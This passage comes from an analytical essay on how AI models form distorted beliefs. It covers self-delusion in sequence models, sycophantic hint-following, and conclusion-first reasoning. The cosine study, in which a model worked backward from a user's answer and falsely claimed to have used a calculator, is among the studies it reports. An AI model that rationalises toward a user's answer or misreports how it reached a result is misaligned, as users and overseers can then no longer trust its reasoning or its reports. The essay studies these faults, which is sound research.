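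But beliefs also depend on things other than evidence when nothing has gone wrong. Johnson describes how people see shaded circles on a flat page as bumps and hollows. Many different scenes could produce the same light at the eye, and the visual system selects one by assuming that light comes from above, as it does in most human surroundings. An animal in the deep sea, where light might often come from below, would do better with the opposite assumption.

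Johnson defends a functional account of bias, on which biases are assumptions that do not come from the evidence but narrow down the conclusions it leaves open. These assumptions can be good or bad, but every learner needs them. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell likewise argued in 1980 that a learning algorithm needs an "inductive bias", because past data alone never determine what it should predict about new cases. Even the patch model has to assume that new patches will be like old ones.

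In a 2025 reply to Johnson, Kelly argues that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as responses to a gap in the evidence. The careless model is one such case. After a failed test, its evidence determines exactly what its credence should be, leaving no gap to fill, and its leaning towards "safe" overrides that evidence.

The distinction this suggests, between influences that fill a gap in the evidence and influences that override it, is not quite enough, because filling a gap can also be harmful. In another of Johnson's examples, a program rejects a woman called Mary for graduate study in mathematics because it learned from the records of past successful students, who were mostly men. Her application may leave her prospects uncertain, and the program fills that gap with a stereotype.

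Some philosophers would ask where the assumption came from. Kelly discusses a person who believes without evidence that pit bulls are dangerous. The belief is innate, because evolution favoured those who held it. Kelly argues that if the belief is true, that is no accident, and the person can know that pit bulls are dangerous. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disagrees, and gives the example of Truenorth, who has inherited a reliable sense of direction but doesn't know it is reliable. When Truenorth points north while blindfolded, he is right every time, but from his own point of view he might as well be guessing.

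A more practical test is whether the belief changes when the believer gets better evidence. A viewer who learns that the page is flat still sees the circles as bumps but stops believing that they are. If Mary's excellent grades would have changed the program's decision, the program was using the stereotype as a provisional guess, though perhaps still an unfair one. If the program would have rejected her anyway, the stereotype was overriding the evidence. So the process is faulty when something with no bearing on the truth prevents a belief from matching the believer's evidence.

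This version still depends on a standard for what the evidence supports, such as Bayes' rule. But it is the most useful of the three answers for studying models, because an investigator can vary the wish, reward or suggestion while keeping the evidence the same.

### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

Sometimes the suggestion comes from the model itself. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give a mathematical account of this fault, which they call self-delusion. It affects sequence models, which learn to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models are the best-known kind.

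In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns to predict the expert's choices and their results, but never sees in advance where the prize is. When the model observes the expert opening box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there.

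Now suppose the model has to imitate the expert. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then updates on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, even though the correct credence is still one half.

Ortega and colleagues distinguish between conditioning on an action and intervening with it. To condition on an action is to treat it as evidence about whatever might have led to it. To intervene is to treat the action as set from outside, so that it tells the model nothing about what came before. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the two updates are:

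- Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The updates differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. That term is informative when the expert acts, but not when the model acts without the expert's knowledge.

A second example shows how self-delusion can persist despite bad results. A gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model with no information about which arm is best pulls arm 3 and loses.

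The expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, so conditioning on the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best by 6. A loss is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best, so it multiplies the odds by 1/3. Together they double the odds. Treating the pull as an intervention leaves out the factor of 6, so the loss cuts the odds to a third of what they were.

| Credence that arm 3 is the best | Conditioning | Intervening |
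|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After pulling arm 3, before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After one loss on arm 3 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| After three losses on arm 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The deluded model becomes more confident in arm 3 every time it pulls that arm and loses. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated 20-round runs of each method. The model settled on the best arm in only one of the conditioning runs. In another, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five rounds. In all three intervening runs, the model ended up pulling mostly the best arm.

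This kind of delusion is defined by how the belief was formed. In the example with the boxes, the model has no grounds for its certainty whichever box it picks, but it is right half the time. Xu and colleagues used "delusion" for a confident error, so a lucky guess about the prize would be a delusion in Ortega's sense but not in theirs. The model's process is also faulty on every account of what makes a process faulty. The model breaks the rule for updating on its own actions, it is certain but wrong half the time, and it bases its belief on a choice that is not evidence.

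However, whether conditioning is a mistake depends on what causes what. If opening a box somehow caused the prize to be in it, the model's certainty would be justified. An investigator who saw only the calculation therefore could not tell whether it was faulty.

For a language model, the actions are the words it writes and the observations are the words it receives. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. When the customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu is tacos, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. In human writing, a statement about a menu is usually some evidence of what is on it, because the writer has probably seen the menu. A model that learned from such writing may treat its own guess as evidence too. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes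 the facts clear, and large when it leaves them ambiguous.

Their remedy is to let the model choose an action during training and then show it what the expert would have done. The less probability the model gave the expert's action, the more it is penalised, and so it learns not to draw conclusions from its own choices. This requires an expert who can respond to whatever situations the model gets into, so recordings of past experts are not enough in general.

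*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) is more optimistic. It suggests first training a model on recordings, so that it learns the structure of the task, and then removing the delusion with a little further training on the correct behaviour. The paper measures delusion by how far the model's choices diverge from those of a policy that can see the hidden fact. In the example with the boxes, the divergence is one bit. But a model that picked a box at random and knew it was guessing would get the same score, so the measure doesn't isolate the mistaken inference.

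There is some evidence that language model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, behave similarly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a manual review of failed attempts on three benchmarks. Agents repeated their own earlier mistakes until the task failed in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because judging which steps were correct was partly subjective. An agent might also repeat a mistake because it can't do any better, not because it takes the mistake as evidence.

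*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The researchers interrupted an agent while it was reasoning about its next move on a grid and added a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed its second-choice move to be correct, though no second look had taken place. The main analysis covered 201 cases in which the agent made a different move without the added sentence. When the agent had given that move a probability below 0.7, the sentence changed its preferred move every time. When the probability was 0.95 or higher, the sentence still changed it in 62.5 per cent of cases. Comparison with neutral and supportive sentences indicated that the effect came mainly from the sentence's content, not from the addition of text.

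The agent was responding to a claim in its own reasoning that came with no new observation. This is not always a fault, since a chain of thought is useful only if later steps can rely on earlier ones, and an honest report of having checked something again deserves some weight. The result is worrying because an unsupported assertion so often outweighed a choice the agent had nearly settled on.

### Requiring both falsehood and a faulty process

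Some definitions combine the two approaches, as the DSM-5 glossary does when it calls a delusion a false belief based on incorrect inference. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a more detailed combination in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001). According to Mele, people deceive themselves in acquiring a belief if four conditions hold:

1. The belief is false.
2. They treat data that are relevant to the belief, or at least seem relevant, in a way that is biased by their motives.
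3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a non-deviant way.
4. The data they have at the time support the opposite belief better.

Suppose a mother badly wants to believe that her son is not taking drugs. She dwells on his good school reports, explains away the needles in his room, and concludes that he is clean. He is taking drugs, so she meets all four conditions.

The requirement of non-deviant causation excludes beliefs caused by freak accidents. Suppose the mother goes for a walk to avoid searching her son's room, slips, injures her head, and wakes up convinced that he is clean. Her avoidance of the evidence helped cause the belief, but through the injury rather than by affecting how she judged the evidence.

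Mele presents the conditions as sufficient for self-deception, not necessary. He allows, for example, that someone might search so selectively that the evidence they find favours the false belief. The last condition would then fail, but the person could still be self-deceived.

He requires the belief to be false because the word "deceived" implies falsehood, but he does not think that falsehood has special importance for how self-deception works. Biased treatment of data can also lead to an improbable belief that happens to be true.

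Suppose the needles belonged to a friend and the son really is clean. The mother reasons exactly as before, and the same intervention would help her reason better, but her son does not need the help she is failing to get him. Dropping the falsehood condition therefore keeps the explanation of her belief but loses the connection to the harm a false belief can do.

Under this definition, investigators also can't rely on a belief's falsehood as a warning sign that it may have been formed badly. They have to judge for themselves what the evidence supported, and people often disagree about this.

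Mele's conditions are too narrow to define distorted belief in models, partly because it is unclear whether models have motives in the relevant sense. The careless patch model also clearly gave the failed test too little weight, but it would not meet the last condition, because a failed test leaves "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely and so does not favour the opposite belief.

### "Both", "either" or two separate words

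A broader definition could still require a belief to be both false and badly formed, or only one of these. The table shows how much this choice matters for the careless model's beliefs about the 100 patches. It counts a belief as badly formed if the patch failed its test.

| What makes a belief distorted | Number of distorted beliefs |
|---|---|
| It is false | 20 |
| It is badly formed | 32 |
| It is both | 16 |
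| It is either | 36 |

These counts treat each update as a separate process. If the relevant process is instead the model's general habit of discounting bad news, all 100 beliefs come from a faulty process, including those where the news was good. This is the generality problem again, and it affects any definition that refers to how beliefs were formed.

Requiring a distorted belief to be both false and badly formed makes sense for explaining a harmful mistake, since it picks out the errors that coincide with poor reasoning. But it leaves out the 16 true beliefs that came from the same mishandling of evidence. Also, if programmers wrote safer patches, more of the model's badly formed beliefs would be true, so the model would seem to improve under this definition even though its reasoning was no better.

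Counting beliefs with either feature as distorted catches everything that might need attention, but the total of 36 combines problems that need different fixes. Four of the beliefs are false only because unsafe patches happened to pass their tests, and a better test might have prevented them. Preventing the other 32 would require changing how the model treats failed tests.

The remaining option is to keep two separate words, as McKay and Dennett do when they say the jealous husband has a delusion but not a misbelief. This makes "distorted" less useful as a label on its own, but it loses no information. An investigator who records separately whether each belief is false and whether it is badly formed can work out how many are both or either, but could not recover those two answers from a combined label alone.

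## Reasoning that starts from its conclusion

The mother who explained away the needles in her son's room started from the conclusion that he was not using drugs and chose her reasoning to fit it. Language models sometimes reason in a similar way. Researchers can study this fault in more detail in a model than in a person, because they can rerun the model on a slightly different question or alter its activations partway through.

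In conclusion-first reasoning, a model settles on an answer before working out the steps it offers in support. The answer shapes the steps instead of resulting from them, and the model would have kept its answer even if an honest attempt at the steps had led to a different one. A reader cannot confirm either point from the argument alone, because a calculation and a rationalisation can contain the same words.

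Having the answer before the steps is not enough to make a model's belief distorted. Suppose someone asks a model whether 221 is prime. It is not, because 13 × 17 = 221. The model could reach an answer and a justification in four ways.

| | The answer has no influence on the steps | The answer influences the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer depends on the steps** | *Working it out.* The model tries one divisor after another, finds 13, and answers "no". | *Testing a guess.* The model suspects that 13 is a factor, so it tries 13 first, and would drop the idea if there were a remainder. |
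| **The answer does not depend on the steps** | *Knowing, then explaining.* The model remembers that 221 is not prime, then goes through the divisors in the usual order and finds 13. | *Conclusion-first reasoning.* The model has settled on "yes", so it reports that 13 leaves a remainder. |

Mathematicians often guess a result and then look for a proof, which is a respectable method as long as a failed proof would change their minds. It is also harmless for a model to recall an answer it knows and then explain it. The explanation adds nothing to the model's grounds for the answer, but it doesn't depend on what the model remembered, so it could still expose a mistake in the recalled answer.

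The definition does not specify what made the model settle on its answer. It could have been a user's wish or good evidence. If it was good evidence, the model has given an unfaithful explanation of a belief that may itself be sound.

### A cosine worked out from the answer

The clearest example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had no calculator and could not compute that cosine directly, but it reported the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

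To find out where the 0.8 came from, the researchers built a substitute for the model out of features, which are units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features had influenced which. The trace suggested the following steps:

1. The model takes the 4 from the user's message.
2. It takes the 5 from the question, and from the words "Multiplying this by 5" in its own response.
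3. It divides 4 by 5.
4. It writes the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine.

The trace came from a substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. The researchers tested it by suppressing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. Suppressing features that linked 4/5 to 0.8, or that prompted the model to say "8", made responses beginning with 8 less likely.

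They also changed the answer the user claimed to have reached, and each time the model produced a chain of thought that ended at the new answer. This tests the definition more directly, because the question stayed the same and the steps changed to suit the conclusion.

For comparison, the researchers gave the model a similar problem with the square root of 0.64 in place of the cosine. That square root is also 0.8, so the same number appears in both chains of thought. This time the trace showed the model computing the square root of 64. When the user suggested different answers, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always found that the root was 8 and gave the correct answer.

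The 0.8 in the cosine problem is correct to one decimal place by luck, if 23423 is in radians, because its cosine is then about 0.755. Someone who checked the step to that precision would have passed it, although the model had not computed the cosine.

When the researchers asked for the same cosine without suggesting an answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. They found no sign of a real calculation in the trace, although their method could have missed one. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. This process is also faulty, but it doesn't start from its conclusion, because the model had no answer to work back from.

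Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why the model used the user's answer at all. Language models move information from one part of a text to another through a mechanism called attention, and the tracing method does not explain what causes the pattern of attention. The model might have been trying to please the user, or it might have treated a sum done by hand as evidence, which would be more reasonable.

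The method also gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They describe the cosine example as somewhat artificial. They also had a clear idea of what they would find, which someone auditing a model for unknown faults would not have.

### Comparing answers with and without a hint

The cosine case shows that conclusion-first reasoning can happen, but not how often. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used a simpler method on thousands of multiple-choice questions. They asked a model each question without a hint, then asked it again with a hint at each option in turn, including the correct one.

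They tested three small open models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from four collections: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, ARC-Challenge for science, AQuA for algebra problems in words, and CommonsenseQA. There were also three kinds of hint:

- A *sycophancy* hint told the model that an expert indicated the answer was, for example, A.
- A *consistency* hint made it look as if the model had already answered A, and then asked it to explain its reasoning.
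- A *metadata* hint put A inside a formatting tag labelled "correct-choice".

Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled each response by comparing the model's two answers. The table shows the labels for a hint at option B.

| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Resistant | A | A |
| Aligned | B | B |

Consistency hints produced the most motivated answers and metadata hints the fewest. The models resisted the hints most often on algebra and followed them more often on common-sense questions, which require less calculation. Gemma, the smallest of the three, followed the hints more often than the others.

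These labels classify an answer by how the model reached it, regardless of whether it is true, which makes them useful for testing a process-based definition. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right without help. Hinting at every option gives 400 prompts, and in 100 of them the hint matches the answer the model would have given anyway. If the model follows every hint, those 100 answers are aligned, and 20 of them are false. The other 300 are motivated, and 20 of those are true because the hint pointed to the right answer on a question the model would otherwise have got wrong.

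However, they do not quite capture conclusion-first reasoning. An earlier study of one Qwen model, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, describes the property more exactly, as whether an answer was "counterfactually dependent on the hint". This description covers what the answer depends on, but not whether the model distorted its reasoning to fit the answer. A model that looked harder at option B because of the hint and then found a good argument for it would also count as motivated.

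### What the probes picked up

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes to predict the labels from a model's activations. For the sycophancy and metadata hints, they excluded every response containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", to limit the probes to cases where the chain of thought did not mention the hint's influence.

They first checked whether a probe could identify the hinted option. They describe one setting in detail, Qwen on MMLU questions with the expert's hint. At the start of the chain of thought, a probe on one of the middle layers identified the hinted option with 0.99 accuracy. Partway through, accuracy fell almost to 0.25, which is chance level for four options. By the end it had risen to 0.95. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares its final answer, even when it never mentions the hint.

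That reading is reasonable, but a model can carry information about a hint without being influenced by it. At the end of the chain of thought, probes could identify the hinted option with high accuracy even when the model had rejected it. A model also has to keep track of a suggestion in order to reason its way to rejecting it.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's main test was whether a probe could pick out motivated answers before the model had written any reasoning. They measured this by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Their probes scored between 0.65 and 0.82. At 0.75, a probe ranks one pair in four the wrong way round, which is good enough to select cases for a closer look but not to determine whether any one answer was motivated.

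They compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which read the whole exchange and judged whether the answer would have been different without the hint. They used only answers that agreed with the hint, since resistance to the hint is obvious once the answer is visible. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it. Probes applied at the end did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. A stronger model might have matched the probes by reading the text, so the result does not show that the text lacks the information.

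It is also unclear what the early probes detect. A model is easier to sway when it is unsure of its answer, and it can only be swayed if the hint differs from the option it already favours. A probe that detected uncertainty, or a mismatch between the hint and the favoured option, could predict motivated answers quite well without detecting any rationalisation. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their probes rely on or whether those features help cause the behaviour.

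### Answers that are predictable before the reasoning starts

Researchers have also looked for early answers without giving the model a hint. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question: spotting anachronisms, checking simple logical deductions, judging whether an action was socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers trained a probe on the activations just after the prompt's closing words, "Let's think step by step", to predict the model's final answer.

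The probes reached an AUC above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They were almost perfect on anachronisms and social questions. They reached only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, which was also the task where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most. The models seem to have worked out more of those answers while writing out the reasoning.

A model that settles on an answer early may still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for an immediate answer, models changed their answers at most 20 per cent of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations. When they instead supplied reasoning that contained a mistake, models abandoned 52 to 78 per cent of their correct answers about anachronisms. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly". The models did not need the reasoning, but contrary reasoning could still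 change their answers. This is closer to knowing an answer and then explaining it than to conclusion-first reasoning, which would have kept the answer regardless.

They then tried steering, or adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it writes. Adding the pattern that their probe associated with "yes" or "no" often flipped the answer. In another paper on this work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, they report a rate of over 50 per cent. That figure needs careful interpretation, because a model too disrupted to think would guess, and guessing flips half of all yes-or-no answers. A more informative result is that the probe's pattern flipped more answers than random patterns of equal strength did, especially in the larger models.

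The steered models' written reasoning is more relevant to the definition. Without steering, one model judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, where a model invents a false premise to support its answer. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

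If a model reasons from its conclusion, changing that conclusion from outside should make it confabulate. But the confabulations are weaker evidence of such reasoning than they seem. The researchers steered the model at every word, so they may have altered the steps directly rather than through the answer. The pattern also seems to represent a general idea such as "implausible" rather than "my answer is no". Confabulation alone was not the usual result either. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, the model judging the reasoning found 47 confabulations, 40 conclusions that did not follow from true premises, and 108 answers with both faults.

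These were also not reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. When Cox and colleagues repeated the work on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the early probes did much worse on everything except anachronisms, and steering flipped few answers. The researchers suspect that such models settle most of their answers while they reason.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that this depends on how hard the question is. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and estimated each model's final answer at many points in its chain of thought. They did this with a probe, by interrupting the model and making it answer at once, and by asking another model to predict the answer from the text so far.

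On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the interruptions often revealed the answer from the start, well before the text did. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate, as one would expect if the model was working out the answer in the text.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers illustrate the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model favoured one option with over 90 per cent confidence, according to the probe, before it wrote anything. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but its confidence did not change. On a question about Python, it first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 it identified the question as being about Python 3, and the probe's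 reading moved to another option at about the same time.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning like the history answer "performative". They add in *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's plainer account of the work, that they do not mean to accuse models of deception. Such reasoning does not necessarily start from its conclusion either. Nobody changed the model's early answer to see whether its account of the four options would change too, and repeating what it already knows may just be a habit that training never discouraged.

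Trusting the first answer may even be sensible. Cox and colleagues point out that a model with good reason to be confident gains little from deriving the answer again, and may do better to keep its first answer than to follow a long argument that contains a mistake. When the first answer is wrong, however, the same policy produces confabulation.

### When following a hint is sound

A model that changes its answer because an expert disagrees with it could be doing what the evidence requires, even though the word "motivated" suggests a fault. The statement "an expert indicates the answer is A" is testimony, and people rely on testimony for most of what they know.

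Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, give a formula for how much weight a hint deserves. Suppose a source picks the correct one of four options with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Its hint should multiply the odds of the option it names by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). If the source is right 90 per cent of the time, this factor is 27, so a model that gave option A a probability of 0.2 should raise it to 0.87 when the source names A. Mirtaheri and Belkin would label the model's new answer motivated, even though it had followed Bayes' rule exactly.

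The expert was usually wrong because the hints pointed to every option in turn, but the model had no way to know that. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that researchers should judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. This standard applies the process-based definition to testimony.

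The pattern across hints fits less well with sound deference. The models followed a tag marking the correct choice least and an answer they had supposedly given earlier most, although the tag is, on its face, stronger evidence. A model might, however, discount a stray answer key. The consistency hint also came with a request to explain the reasoning behind an answer, which is close to asking for a rationalisation, so some of the "motivated" responses may have been attempts to follow that instruction.

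More recent models don't follow hints blindly. In July 2026, researchers repeated an older hint experiment on ten Claude models. All of them still followed hints, but less often when the hint was incorrect. Its correctness would make no difference if the hint alone determined the answer, so the models' own view of the question must also have affected their answers.

This does not show that the models checked the hint before accepting it. A correct hint could change an answer only where the model had been wrong on its own, and models are often less confident on such questions. A model that gave every hint the same weight would therefore still follow correct hints more often. Some of the apparent effect may also be chance, since models sometimes correct their own mistakes when asked again without a hint, and there were few questions of this kind.

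### Telling deference from rationalisation

One way to test whether a model's deference is sound is to keep the hint the same and change who gives it. Guo and colleagues did this with small models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, attributing the same suggestion to a professor, a friend or a dog and sampling hundreds of answers to each question. The professor's hint had the most effect, but the dog's had about as much effect as the friend's.

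They also varied the source's stated accuracy for Qwen and Gemma. A source that is right 25 per cent of the time on four-option questions does no better than chance, so its hints should have no effect, and hints from a less accurate source should count against the option it names. Both models still moved towards the hinted option, even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at zero. The models were deferring to the source, but with little regard to its reliability. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should have raised the effect by 5.89 on the logarithmic scale that measures weight of evidence, but raised it by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Even hints from a source described as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" had a small positive effect on average.

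Stronger models do better. Shapira and colleagues tested four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that they followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually sided with the source. Telling the models whether the user or only a private grader would see their answer also made little difference, although it should have mattered if they were trying to please the user.

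A low rate of agreement is not evidence of good judgement either. Given a mixture of true and false suggestions, Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of those from a user and 27 per cent of those from a credible source. Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent. Sonnet 5 looks far more suggestible, but it also distinguished more sharply between the user and the credible source. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measures that account for this by comparing a model's change of view with the change Bayes' rule requires. These measures can be used without knowing the correct answer.

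Deference and capitulation may be hard to tell apart inside a model. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared cases where a model dropped a correct answer because the user questioned it with cases where it corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant note. In the four open models studied, many of the same neurons and attention components drove both behaviors, and training a model to resist pressure often made it less responsive to evidence too. This overlap raises doubt about whether a probe could tell a sound update from a faulty one.

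These experiments all measure how far a hint moves the answer. To separate rationalisation from deference, an experiment would also have to examine the reasoning steps, because a model that rationalises changes its claims about the subject to suit the hint, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the cosine problem. A model that merely deferred would have no reason to change those claims. It could have written that it was unable to compute the cosine, but that the user's hint of 4 implied a value of 0.8.

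Researchers could therefore vary the source's reliability and the hinted option independently, and check both the answers and the factual claims in the reasoning. If the answers change with the source's reliability while the claims stay the same, the model is deferring. If the claims change with the hinted option, it is rationalising, however reliable the source. Researchers could then withdraw the hint, for example by telling the model that the expert was answering a different question. A model that had only deferred should return to its original answer, but one that had rationalised might keep the new answer, because its arguments for it would no longer seem to depend on the expert.

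Those arguments can distort a belief even when following the hint was sound. The model that moved from 0.2 to 0.87 on the expert's word was right to do so. But if it then writes an argument for option A and treats it as independent evidence of the same strength, it counts the expert's word twice, multiplying the odds by 27 again and ending above 0.99. A user can also mistake such an argument for independent evidence. Someone who worked out a sum by hand and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to check it would have seen what looked like a separate calculation agreeing with theirs, when the model had only divided their answer by 5.

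## Giving evidence less weight than it deserves

Evidence discounting occurs when a model gives a piece of evidence less weight than it deserves, as the careless model in the patch example does with failed tests. Counting an expert's word twice is the opposite error, because it gives that word too much weight.

### Even-handed and one-sided discounting

To describe a reasoner that departs from Bayes' rule, we can raise the likelihood ratio to a power *w*:

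new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)ʷ

A weight of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a weight of 0 ignores the evidence. Weights between 0 and 1 discount it, and weights above 1 exaggerate it. The careless model uses a weight of 1 for passed tests and 1/2 for failed ones, so a failure halves its odds instead of dividing them by four.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) models how people revise their beliefs when they work with an AI system. One of its models is a version of Bayes' rule that applies a single weight to all evidence. Another gives less weight only to evidence that conflicts with what the person already believes. Psychologists call a general tendency to update too little "conservatism", as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) explains, and they associate underweighting only the conflicting evidence with confirmation bias.

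Discounting only unfavorable evidence does more damage than discounting all evidence equally. Suppose an unsafe patch fails four of five independent tests, which is the typical result. Bayes' rule lowers a starting credence of 0.8 that the patch is safe to 0.06. A model that halves the weight of every result ends at 0.33, and more tests would bring it closer to zero. A model that halves only the weight of failures ends at 0.5. If it gave failures a quarter of their proper weight, the single pass would cancel out the four failures, and its credence would stay at 0.8. With any weight below that, more testing would tend to make it more confident that the unsafe patch was safe.

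### When a discount is correct

Giving weak evidence little weight is not a fault. Suppose there is a 4 in 9 chance that the test is broken, in which case it passes or fails patches at random. A safe patch would then fail a third of the time and an unsafe one two thirds of the time, so a failure should halve the odds that the patch is safe, as it did for the careless model. The model would still be wrong to give passed tests full weight, because a pass from a test this doubtful should only double those odds.

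Even one-sided discounting can be correct. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a slow network. If such reasons make a test fail 2 times in 7 but never make it pass, a pass should still multiply the odds by 4, while a failure should only halve them. The careless model would then be following Bayes' rule.

Unequal weights are a fault only if they depend on the wrong thing, such as the model's current opinion rather than the test's reliability. An investigator who knows what the model was told about the test could check this by starting the model from a credence of 0.2 instead of 0.8. A model that discounts failures because the test is flaky will still discount them, while one that discounts evidence against its current opinion will start discounting passes.

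A strong opinion can also be a good reason to distrust a source that contradicts it. If a model is 99 per cent sure that the patch is safe, a failure on the test with a 4 in 9 chance of being broken should raise its credence that the test is broken from 0.44 to 0.66. If the model is undecided about the patch, a failure should leave that credence at 0.44. But in both cases the failure should halve the odds that the patch is safe, so the model's confidence doesn't change how much the result counts against the patch.

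In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Both sides became more convinced of what they already thought. The psychologists saw nothing wrong in principle with giving more credit to studies that agree with a well-supported view, and criticised people only for holding the original view too strongly.

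Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), rejects this defence because it makes a person's conclusion depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. In the patch example, a model with no opinion about the patch runs two equally good tests, and one passes and the other fails. Under Bayes' rule the results cancel out, and the model ends at 0.5 whichever came first. If the model instead gives half weight to evidence against its current view, it ends at 0.67 when the pass comes first and 0.33 when the failure does. The evidence is the same in both cases, so at least one of these credences must be wrong.

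### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

According to research that Kelly cites, people in experiments such as the death penalty one examine studies that contradict their views more closely than studies that support them, and many of the flaws they find are real.

Kelly thinks this makes a difference. He imagines Socrates offering Cebes an argument that people have immortal souls, which Cebes does not believe. If Cebes rejects the argument merely because he thinks its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. But if his disbelief makes him examine the argument closely enough to notice that a key word changes meaning halfway through, he has a good reason to reject it, because that flaw is there whatever he believes.

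The same applies to explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. Someone who believes in deterrence will probably accept that explanation, while a sceptic will look for another. If the sceptic finds a plausible alternative, the figures should persuade them less. So two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data because one has thought of more explanations. Scientists also spend more effort on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results that fit it, and Kelly does not think this is unreasonable.

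However, checking the evidence on one side more closely leaves a biased selection. A model might investigate every failed test, correctly discard the flaky ones, and never check a passed test for errors. It would give each remaining result the right weight, but together those results would lean towards "safe". Kelly argues that people who unknowingly do this can still be reasonable in following the evidence they have. He compares them to someone who learns about a man called Leopold from a single source, without knowing that it passes on only bad news. Once people learn about the bias, they should become less confident in the views it has favoured.

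A process-based definition that covers only how a model weighs its evidence would exclude the fault in the model that checks only failed tests. To include that fault, the definition also has to cover how the model collected and filtered its evidence.

### Expecting no change on average

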